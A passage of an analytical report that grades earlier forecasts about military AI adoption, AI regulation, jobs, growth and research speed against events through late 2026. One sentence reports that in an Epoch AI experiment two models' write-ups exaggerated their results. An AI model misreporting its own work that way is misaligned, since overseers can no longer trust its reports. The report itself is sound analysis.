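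General-purpose models reduced the data problem for office work because they arrive already trained. A language model can summarise a contract it has never seen, but it can't predict engine failures without maintenance records. Hunter and colleagues at CSIS had called groundwork such as good data and skilled staff "crucial to successful AI adoption". This partly held, because more than a million people at the Pentagon began using AI before most of the groundwork was ready, while logistics and targeting still depend on that groundwork. One could also say it fully held, since trying a chatbot falls well short of successful adoption.

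The military has tried several ways to get skilled people. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta, lieutenant colonels in its reserve. In December it created a career field for officers who specialise in AI. In 2021 the commissioners had asked for dedicated posts of this kind.

Procurement improved the most. Sayler wrote that the defence acquisition process "may need to be adapted" for technologies like AI. The Department of Defense has since made more use of prototype agreements that avoid many of the usual contract rules, and in June and July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Sayler's claim is consistent with these changes, but the word "may" makes it impossible to check.

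### Companies and the terms of use

Sayler also reported that some AI companies were unwilling to work with the Pentagon on ethical grounds and that others feared losing their intellectual property. In 2018 Google had decided not to renew its Maven contract after thousands of employees protested. Both statements described conditions at the time, so they get no grade, but some companies' positions on military work had changed greatly by 2025. OpenAI removed a ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

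The argument then moved from whether companies would sell to the military to who would decide how it used their products. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day and said it contained similar limits.

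Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington let a related designation stand for now.

Both sides had a serious argument. The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier of aircraft doesn't get to choose the targets. Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough to choose targets without people, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. Allen and Chan wrote in 2017 that relations between the government and leading AI researchers were "fraught with tension", a description that fits 2026 at least as well.

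### AI safety bodies

The Belfer report recommended that governments set up formal organisations for AI safety. Sayler reported that analysts' most immediate concern was perhaps the lack of an independent body to "develop and enforce AI safety standards". Britain announced the first government AI safety institute in late October 2023, and the United States announced its own within a week. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before release.

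These bodies do part of what Sayler described. They write guidance and test models, but they can't force a company to submit a model or change it. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Both kept testing models, with more emphasis on threats such as cyber attacks and foreign models. Allen and Chan made a recommendation rather than a prediction, so it isn't graded here, but they were early. Governments took six years to act on the idea and did so only after ChatGPT.

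### Pressure for tougher rules

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence predicted that pressure for "more" and "tougher" regulation was "probably inevitable", and its closing chapter repeated the sentence without "probably". Both versions held up, though the prediction was fairly safe. In September 2025 California required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law that December. That same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July against a pause on such laws.

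The panel thought it unlikely that American law would treat AI "comprehensively in the near term", given how the country's agencies divide up their work. Congress had passed no general AI law by September 2021, and still had not by December 2026. Agencies used their existing powers instead. The panel had listed the Federal Trade Commission as the regulator for consumer AI, and in October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

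The panel also expected legal liability for harm caused by AI to "increase in salience", and it did. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash while its driver-assistance system was on. Families have also sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides.

The panel was less successful when it advised against regulating AI in general. It argued that AI had no clear definition, that "it isn't any one thing", and that the risks differ from one field to another. It made this argument because it assumed every application would be a separate system. The European Commission took a similar approach in its April 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which mostly regulated uses, such as hiring software. After ChatGPT came out, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, because one model could now have thousands of uses.

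The Act came into force in August 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about thirty times as many as GPT-3. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks. The Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. In May 2026 European negotiators agreed to delay its main rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. Someone who agreed with the 2016 panel could cite this delay as evidence that one law for all of AI is unworkable, though the rules on general-purpose models took effect on time.

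### Measures as radical as those of the early nuclear age

Allen and Chan's boldest policy prediction was that governments would consider measures as radical as those of the early nuclear age. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The same year, Congress gave the American government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb.

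Governments were discussing some strong measures for AI by 2026. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme to develop general AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to use a Cold War law to compel the company's cooperation. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that a bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

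Diplomacy has been more cautious. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). These measures resemble the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 more than the plan of 1946. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The American treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this.

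On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office wrote in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter (2026) reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI law.

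The Belfer claim partly held. Heads of government now talk about losing control of AI, which would have sounded eccentric in 2017, but none has proposed anything as drastic as international ownership. Because "consider" is a weak word, a generous reader could say the claim fully held based on the Manhattan Project recommendation alone.

### Why slow adoption was easier to predict than radical policy

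RAND and CSIS could see the causes of slow adoption when they wrote. The Pentagon plans its spending about two years ahead, using a process that the NSCAI called nearly identical to the one introduced there in 1961. When GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, the services had already drawn up most of their plans for fiscal 2022. An office that wanted to build on GPT-3 through the normal process might have had to wait for the fiscal 2023 budget, which Congress didn't pass until the end of December 2022, two and a half years after the model's release and a month after ChatGPT's. Budget rules, old records and security approvals change slowly, so it was reasonable to expect them to still cause delays years later.

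These forecasts deserve moderate credit, because armies usually adopt new technology slowly. They also assumed the Pentagon would have to build or heavily adapt each system. When companies offered a finished product that needed little training and senior officials wanted people to use it, a million people tried it in two months. Forecasts of slow adoption will probably be less accurate for office work and analysis than for weapons, which still need testing and new hardware.

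Radical policy depends much more on particular events and who is in office. The proposals of 1946 followed Hiroshima, and no AI disaster has had a similar effect. American policy also changed direction, which none of the six sources foresaw. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and by November 2026 he was discussing guardrails with Xi. The nuclear analogy helped Allen and Chan foresee what kinds of measures governments might discuss, but it did not help them foresee when, or whether anyone would adopt them.

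| Source | Wording | Reasoning style | Question type | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | Much higher spending on core AI "required to drive the rate of AI adoption higher" | Trend extrapolation | Timing of adoption | Not yet due; leans towards partly held |
| NSCAI, 2021 | "within five years we will lose our ability to project power" (borrowed forecast from 2017) | Summary of existing literature | Behaviour of states | Failed |
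| NSCAI, 2021 | "flat or declining defense budgets" (borrowed forecast) | Summary of existing literature | Behaviour of states | Partly held |
| RAND, 2019 | AI for office systems at scale within five years (paraphrase) | Expert consensus | Timing of adoption | Failed |
| RAND, 2019 | Most AI that supports missions at scale in five to ten years (paraphrase) | Expert consensus | Timing of adoption | Not yet due; leans towards held |
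| RAND, 2019 | Most AI in weapons at scale after more than ten years (paraphrase) | Expert consensus | Timing of adoption | Not yet due; leans towards held |
| RAND, 2019 | "exceedingly difficult for the JAIC to succeed" | Expert consensus | Behaviour of states | Held |
| CSIS, 2018 | Groundwork "crucial to successful AI adoption" | Expert consensus | Timing of adoption | Partly held |
| CRS, 2019 | Defence acquisition process "may need to be adapted" | Summary of existing literature | Behaviour of states | Not checkable; matches events |
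| AI100, 2016 | Pressure for tougher regulation "probably inevitable" | Expert consensus | Behaviour of states | Held |
| AI100, 2016 | American law unlikely to treat AI "comprehensively in the near term" | Trend extrapolation | Behaviour of states | Held |
| AI100, 2016 | Liability for harm caused by AI "will increase in salience" | Expert consensus | Effect on society | Held |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Governments will consider measures as radical as those of the early nuclear age (paraphrase) | Historical analogy | Behaviour of states | Partly held |

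## Predictions about jobs, growth and the pace of research

National security writers took an interest in jobs partly because mass unemployment could push governments towards radical measures. Allen and Chan's 2017 Belfer report covered economic power as well as war and espionage, and RAND's *The Risks of Artificial Intelligence to Security and the Future of Work* (2017) covered both security and jobs. The AI100 panel, though, made the most specific predictions about work.

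### Tasks, jobs and young workers

The panel wrote that AI would "likely replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term", and it expected AI to create new occupations. Both predictions were correct as of September 2021, the five-year deadline. American employers were complaining that they couldn't find enough workers, and technology companies were paying many people to label data for AI systems. Neither prediction was difficult, because few AI systems of the time could do a whole job.

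The panel also expected employment to keep changing gradually, "often without a sharp transition". One of its members, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, has since helped produce the most detailed American evidence on the question. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

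Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. The shortfall is therefore:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other employment, a gap that had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

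Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused all this. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. Rising interest rates, which made companies cautious about hiring in 2022, are another possible explanation, though the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports similar findings on young workers from other studies in the United States and Britain, with the effects starting in 2022. That timing weakens the AI explanation, since ChatGPT came out on the last day of November that year.

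Evidence from other countries is mixed. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak job market for beginners in general may explain part of the American gap too.

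The prediction of gradual change covers the period up to 2030 and seems to be holding so far, though the change may not feel gradual to graduates looking for a first job in customer service.

The panel also thought it "highly unlikely" that AI would replace all human jobs within a single generation. That prediction can't be fully judged until the 2040s. It looks less safe than it did in 2016, but for it to be wrong, AI would have to master both physical and office work.

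### Why office work was exposed first

The panel named radiologists, truck drivers and gardeners as workers AI might affect, but did not say who would be first. The best-known estimates of the period came from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which gave the probability that computers could take over each occupation.

| Occupation | Expectation before 2020 | Situation in 2026 |
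|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 79% (Frey and Osborne); named by AI100 | Driverless trucks on a few routes |
| Gardeners | Named by AI100 | Little visible effect |
| Radiologists | Named by AI100 | Hospitals short of them |
| Customer service staff | 55% (Frey and Osborne) | Fewer young workers; older ones mostly unaffected |
| Software developers | 4% (Frey and Osborne) | Fewer young workers; AI writes much of the code |

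Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng (2026), in the Chinese-language article *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*, that radiologists who use AI can read far more scans and that hospitals responded by wanting more radiologists.

Forecasters based their predictions on earlier automation, which took over routine work first. The AI100 panel noted that digital technology had so far mostly affected "the skilled middle, such as travel agents". Writing and programming looked safer because nobody could reduce them to a list of rules. The panel expected people to concentrate on what machines do less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression". That forecast has probably failed, now that AI proves famous conjectures and writes songs, though a defender could say that most professional artists and scientists are still human. Americans for Responsible Innovation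 (2025), an advocacy group, listed creative work among the tasks that people had thought immune to automation until generative AI arrived.

Language models learn from written text, and office work produces far more of it than gardening does. Brynjolfsson's team suggested a similar reason why young workers suffer most. AI can replace knowledge from books and courses, which is most of what new graduates offer, but it makes the unwritten knowledge of experienced staff more useful. Experienced staff can also check routine work just as well when AI does it as when beginners did.

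Some of this was foreseeable. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers find adult reasoning easier than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The AI100 panel noted that software had taken over parts of first-year lawyers' jobs. It also warned that a larger share of the workforce "may, in the long run, lose well-paying 'cognitive' jobs" than had lost factory jobs. The word "may" makes the warning impossible to check, but it shows that the panel was mainly wrong about the order and timing of job losses. The panel had in mind middle-aged factory workers who lost good jobs, whereas the people affected so far are mostly young and were never hired.

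By the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, other writers had moved the date forward. In *Automation, AI & Work*, Tyson and Zysman (2022) described AI as replacing people in routine "and increasingly nonroutine cognitive tasks".

### Men without work and the resource curse

Allen and Chan took their gloomiest economic forecast from Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. He expected AI and related technologies to cut demand for labour so much that by 2050 the US might have "a third of men between the ages of 25 and 54 not working".

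According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 14% of these men had no job in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2016. To reach a third by 2050, the share would have to rise by about 0.8 percentage points a year, roughly four times as fast as it rose between the late 1960s and 2016. The lack of any rise so far is only weak evidence against the forecast, because people now struggling to find a first job at 22 will be 46 in 2050.

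The Belfer report also described a scenario similar to the "resource curse". In some oil-rich countries, the few people who control the wells take much of the income, and the government can live on oil money without needing a productive population. Other industries often decline because the oil boom draws investment away from them. Allen and Chan thought automation might have a similar effect on developed countries, with the owners of the machines in place of those who control the wells.

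The gains from AI have been concentrated. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out. He also found signs that other industries are being squeezed. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on building factories fell by 22% in a year. One cause is that demand from the AI boom pushes up interest rates, which discourages other projects. But factory building had been unusually high after the government began subsidising it in 2022, so some decline was likely anyway.

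The scenario partly matches events so far, but its political half has not happened. The American government still raises most of its money from income and payroll taxes, so it needs people to have jobs. The AI100 panel had warned that a shift of spending from wages to machines could destabilise state budgets that depend on these taxes.

### What AI has added to growth

Allen and Chan wrote that AI "could result in a new industrial revolution", but the word "could" makes this prediction impossible to check. The evidence on growth still matters because several of their other ideas depend on AI making its owners much richer.

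Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy, a set of 284 equations, to estimate what GDP would have been without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumed that the country imported 75% of what this money bought, and imports add nothing to GDP. If S is the extra spending and m is the imported share, the direct effect is roughly:

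S × (1 − m) = 1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3%

The full model produced about the same result. Adding the stock market boom, which leads shareholders to spend more, brought the total to about 0.6%, with unemployment 0.3 percentage points lower. Furman stressed that this is one model and not the definitive truth.

A year earlier, Furman had calculated that the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in early 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology, according to Lichtenberg (2025) in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. That calculation removed the spending but not the imports that came with it, so it made the economy look far more dependent on AI than the later model does.

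Both figures are about building AI. An industrial revolution would have to come from using it, and the effects of using it are still small. Furman told Feng that AI might have added about half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019. He expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to around 2.5%, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Mihov was more pessimistic, calculating that in 2026 the country was producing less with the same workers and equipment. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

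The AI100 panel had anticipated one objection to such figures, that GDP misses much of the value of free digital goods. If a chatbot saves someone an hour on a tax form, GDP does not change.

### Whether AI speeds up invention

In another Belfer scenario, AI speeds up invention. This has gone furthest in mathematics. Carollo and colleagues cite AI coding tools and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases, as examples of faster research. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI also released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, called the two big open problems in optimisation. One solution is a new algorithm for linear programming, which airlines and factories use to plan their work. Airlines may not notice a difference for some time, because the older methods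 were already fast in practice.

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a finished proof. Research in other fields involves experiments, judgement about which questions are worth asking, and results that take longer to verify. AI research falls somewhere between the two. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). But in a post that month on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led only 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the increase is more reliable than the exact percentages.

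Suppose that AI did a share s of the research instantly and people took as long as before over the rest. Research would then go faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s)

If AI does 26% of the work, the formula gives a pace of research about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it gives 10 times, so most of the acceleration would come late, when people had little left to do. The real gain may be smaller, because someone still has to supervise the AI's share, or larger, because AI can run experiments that nobody would have had time for.

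*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested the harder part of AI research, inventing new methods. Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

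The scenario matches events in mathematics and programming, but only partly in AI research. METR measured a faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026. This could be a sign that AI is now speeding up AI research more generally, but better chips and bigger budgets may also have contributed.

### Breakaway leads and small countries

If AI improves AI, a country that is ahead might use its lead to get further ahead. Suppose that a rival follows the same path as the leader, T months later, and that capability doubles every d months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of:

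2^(T/d)

A leader whose systems double in capability every year is about 1.5 times as capable as a rival seven months behind. If the systems double in capability every three months, the leader is about 5 times as capable. Faster progress can therefore make the same delay much more dangerous. The leader would break away completely only if the delay itself grew, which would probably require the leader to keep its methods secret or the rival to run short of chips.

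By late 2026, the best Chinese models were still within months of the best American ones, and no American company had visibly left its competitors behind.

Allen and Chan also predicted that small countries with a significant edge in AI "will punch far above their weight", because population would matter less for national power. This cannot be tested yet, since no small country has such an edge. The United Arab Emirates has come closest to buying one, with its own Falcon language models and plans for enormous data centres, but it needs American permission to import the best chips. Training a leading model has become so expensive that a country's size may matter more than it did in 2017. If chipmaking counts as part of AI, as it did for the NSCAI, the prediction has arguably already come true for Taiwan and the Netherlands. Both have influence because of their position in chipmaking, though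 the Dutch government has used its influence largely in line with American requests.

| Source | Wording | Reasoning style | Question type | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI100, 2016 | AI will "likely replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term" | Expert consensus | Effect on society | Held |
| AI100, 2016 | AI "will also create new kinds of jobs" | Expert consensus | Effect on society | Held |
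| AI100, 2016 | Employment will change gradually, "often without a sharp transition" | Trend extrapolation | Effect on society | Not yet due; leans towards held |
| AI100, 2016 | Replacement of all human jobs within a generation "highly unlikely" | Expert consensus | Effect on society | Not yet due |
| AI100, 2016 | People will focus on tasks "including complex reasoning and creative expression" | Expert consensus | Technical capability | Not yet due; leans towards failed |
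| AI100, 2016 | Many workers "may, in the long run, lose well-paying 'cognitive' jobs" | Historical analogy | Effect on society | Not checkable; early signs match |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | A third of men aged 25–54 not working by 2050 (paraphrase of a borrowed forecast) | Summary of existing literature | Effect on society | Not yet due |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Automation brings a "resource curse" (paraphrase) | Scenario writing | Effect on society | Not checkable; partly matches events |
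| Belfer Center, 2017 | AI "could result in a new industrial revolution" | Historical analogy | Effect on society | Not checkable |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | AI speeds up invention itself (paraphrase) | Scenario writing | Technical capability | Not checkable; partly matches events |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | A country with a lead pulls away through self-reinforcing progress (paraphrase) | Scenario writing | Behaviour of states | Not checkable; does not match events so far |
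| Belfer Center, 2017 | Small countries with an edge in AI "will punch far above their weight" | Historical analogy | Behaviour of states | Not yet due |

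## Which institutions, reasoning styles and questions gave accurate foresight

The eight tables of graded claims list 112 forecasts. Of these, 27 held, 19 partly held and 6 failed. Another 28 are not yet due, and nobody can check the other 32. Comparisons between institutions, ways of reasoning or kinds of question therefore depend on the 52 settled claims, fewer than half of the total.

To compare groups of different sizes, it helps to turn the grades into one score, with half credit for claims that partly held:

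score = (held + ½ × partly held) / (held + partly held + failed)

For all settled claims, that gives (27 + 9.5) / 52, or 70%. This percentage alone can't show skill, because the authors chose what to predict. The count excludes the forecast of spending on military robots, which was partly correct, because that forecast was used to demonstrate the grading rules.

### Institutions

| Institution | Claims | Held | Partly held | Failed | Not yet due | Not checkable | Score |
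|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRS | 11 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 (27%) | 88% of 8 |
| AI100 | 35 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 3 (9%) | 72% of 16 |
| Belfer Center | 38 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 20 (53%) | 68% of 14 |
| NSCAI | 19 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 (26%) | 64% of 11 |
| RAND | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 (13%) | 50% of 2 |
| CSIS | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% of 1 |
| All | 112 | 27 | 19 | 6 | 28 | 32 (29%) | 70% of 52 |

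CRS has the best score, but it comes from eight claims. If every institution had a true success rate of 70%, luck alone would typically move a score based on n claims by about:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

CRS scored 18 percentage points above the average, but the standard error for eight claims is 16 points. Changing one of its grades from held to failed would lower its score to 75%. RAND and CSIS have three settled claims between them, so their scores mean almost nothing.

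More than half of Allen and Chan's Belfer claims can't be checked, mainly because they include all 16 of the scenarios in the tables. Without the scenarios, the share that can't be checked falls to 18%.

The institutions also made predictions over different time spans. Nearly half of AI100's claims are not yet due. If every claim that now leans toward being right or wrong ended up that way, AI100's score would slip to 68% of 31 claims, and RAND's would rise to 79% of seven. The combined score for all the sources would hardly change, at 71%.

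### Whether caution explains the best score

Analysts at CRS mostly reported what other people expected, and did so in mild terms. None of their eight settled claims includes a year. Across all the tables, only six settled claims include a year or a number of years, and four of those six failed: the two borrowed dates for self-driving cars, the general's warning about American power, and RAND's five-year timeline for office systems. Two of the 46 settled claims without a date failed.

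An author could avoid most failures by leaving the date out of a forecast, so the CRS analysts' score doesn't prove that they had better foresight than the others. It doesn't mean they were worse forecasters either.

The reports also seem to have used "likely" for things that were close to certain. Of nine settled claims containing words such as "likely", "unlikely" or "probably", eight held and one partly held. If "likely" means 70%, two or three of the nine should have turned out wrong, and the chance of all nine coming out at least partly right is about 4%. Reading the word as 70% gives each claim that held a Brier score of 0.09, which looks excellent but mostly reflects easy questions.

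Easy questions helped the other institutions too. Of the 27 claims that held, 11 were safe bets, loosely worded, or about something already under way. These 11 included five of AI100's ten successes and four of Allen and Chan's six.

Hedged forecasts also deserve less credit because they are harder to prove wrong. Allen and Chan wrote that forgeries would defeat some forensic tests, and they were right. CRS repeated the idea but said only that this "may" happen, so it gets no credit. CRS was firmer about China, where it expected civilian AI to reach the army, a forecast that could have proved wrong.

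### Shared subjects and shared people

It is fairer to compare institutions that made forecasts about the same thing, and there are three good cases. AI100 and the Belfer Center both repeated optimistic dates for self-driving cars, and both were wrong. The Belfer Center, CRS and the NSCAI all correctly expected AI to become important in cyber operations. The same three expected forged media to become hard to detect, and events matched what each wrote, although two of the Belfer and CRS claims lost marks for timing or wording. In these cases, no institution succeeded where another failed. This suggests that the subject mattered more than the institution, though three cases can't settle it.

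The institutions were not independent of each other. Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist at Microsoft, founded AI100 and sat on the committee that oversaw its 2016 report, then became one of the NSCAI's fifteen commissioners. Jason Matheny, the IARPA director for whom Allen and Chan wrote the Belfer report, joined the same commission and has run RAND since 2022. Allen later worked at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, whose prospects RAND doubted in 2019, and then moved to CSIS.

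The institutions also drew on one another's reports. CRS took its forecast about "hackable things" and its comparison with the F-35 from the Belfer report. When several institutions agreed, they were sometimes repeating one argument, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

Some forecasters also supplied the evidence used to grade their own forecasts. Brynjolfsson, for example, was on the AI100 panel, and his payroll data are used to test its claims about jobs. This is a potential conflict of interest, but his findings count somewhat against the panel's prediction of gradual change, so there is no sign that it biased the grade.

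### Reasoning styles

| Reasoning style | Claims | Held | Partly held | Failed | Not yet due | Not checkable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | 32 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 7 (22%) | 77% of 13 |
| Trend extrapolation | 37 | 12 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 3 (8%) | 72% of 23 |
| Summary of existing literature | 19 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 (16%) | 63% of 12 |
| Historical analogy | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 (38%) | 63% of 4 |
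| Scenario writing | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 (100%) | None |

The four scores differ by at most 15 points, about what chance would produce with so few claims. The styles also overlap, since a panel that agrees on a forecast may have reached it by extending a trend.

Literature summaries did worst because of the forecasts they borrowed. The nine settled claims that were borrowed score 50%, against 74% for the 43 that authors made themselves. All three borrowed forecasts with a date failed, while none of the six without a date did. Authors who copy a date can easily lose the definitions behind it. The AI100 panel did this when it repeated a forecast that had counted partly self-driving cars.

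### How well expert consensus did elsewhere

The best outside test of expert consensus is Grace and colleagues' survey of 352 researchers, which the research group AI Impacts published in 2016. It asked about general AI and also in which years AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry. Levermore (2023) checked which tasks AI had publicly done by February 2023 and judged that there were ten, while the researchers' median answers implied about nine. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21 in the version of his analysis on AI Impacts' main site and 0.19 in the blog version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*.

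Levermore also tested how the score would have changed if the researchers had been more or less optimistic. It would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and to between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version, if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. So they got the overall pace about right.

They were less good at saying which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored:

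0.31 × (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.21

That is the researchers' score on the main site. Nobody knew the 31% in advance, and Levermore's method slightly penalised the researchers by rounding their probabilities down. The order they predicted for the tasks also had some value, since the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled the dates among the tasks, although he tried only one shuffle.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same survey separately and found six tasks that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue. He then looked at AI Impacts' summer 2022 repeat, which put the same questions to mostly different researchers. Nine tasks came earlier than that group expected and none came later. The group had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming that early. ChatGPT did five of the tasks about three months after the survey, when the group had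 expected them to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for an easy or a hard problem, whatever the current year is. If so, the 2016 group was partly lucky. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, halfway between not moving at all and always staying the same number of years away.

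Longer forecasts were much worse. The 2016 group gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals by 2066. OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, forty years earlier, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. The median date for machines that can outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys a year apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted. Wording also affected the forecasts. The 2016 group's answer for human-level AI was 2061 when AI Impacts asked about tasks and 2138 when it asked about occupations.

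The AI100 panel's record fits this split. Its consensus about tasks and new jobs over the following five years was right. Its clearest long-range mistake so far was to predict that people would concentrate on complex reasoning and creative work, and this mistake resembles the researchers' mistake about theorems.

### Extending trends

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gave a probability for each of his forecasts for 2017 and scored them a year later. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the score from always saying 50%. His calculation includes one forecast he had said he would leave out, and without it the score is 0.21.

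He did best when he could extend an existing trend. Three of his forecasts concerned scores on a set of Atari video games, which researchers had measured for years, and all three came true. Those three had a Brier score of 0.12, while the other eight scored 0.25, no better than guessing. He had based some of the failed forecasts on the views of a few optimistic experts and others on how fashionable a research topic was.

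Eleven forecasts is a very small sample, and two of the three Atari forecasts describe the same result. That result came from a system that used far more computing power than its predecessors. With resources like those of earlier systems, the best score was 223% of a professional tester's, below the 300 to 500% range that Brundage had given. So the trend continued because of greater spending on computing, as did the decade of rapid progress that Allen and Chan forecast.

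Across the six sources, trend extrapolation scored slightly below consensus, perhaps partly because the label covers two different methods. Allen and Chan extrapolated from measurable quantities when they forecast private spending and the price of robotic weapons. The AI100 panel based its forecast about self-driving cars on an impression of fast progress, with no data over time on the rare events that cause crashes. Brundage's results suggest that only extrapolation from measurable quantities works well. The tables alone can't confirm this, because it isn't always clear which method an author used.

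None of the outside scorings tests historical analogy, and four settled claims can't say much about it.

### Scenarios and threat analysis

None of Allen and Chan's 16 scenarios fully matches the world of 2026. Nine partly match it, two match a few cases, and five do not match so far. The matches are hard to interpret because a scenario with no date or number can partly match many outcomes.

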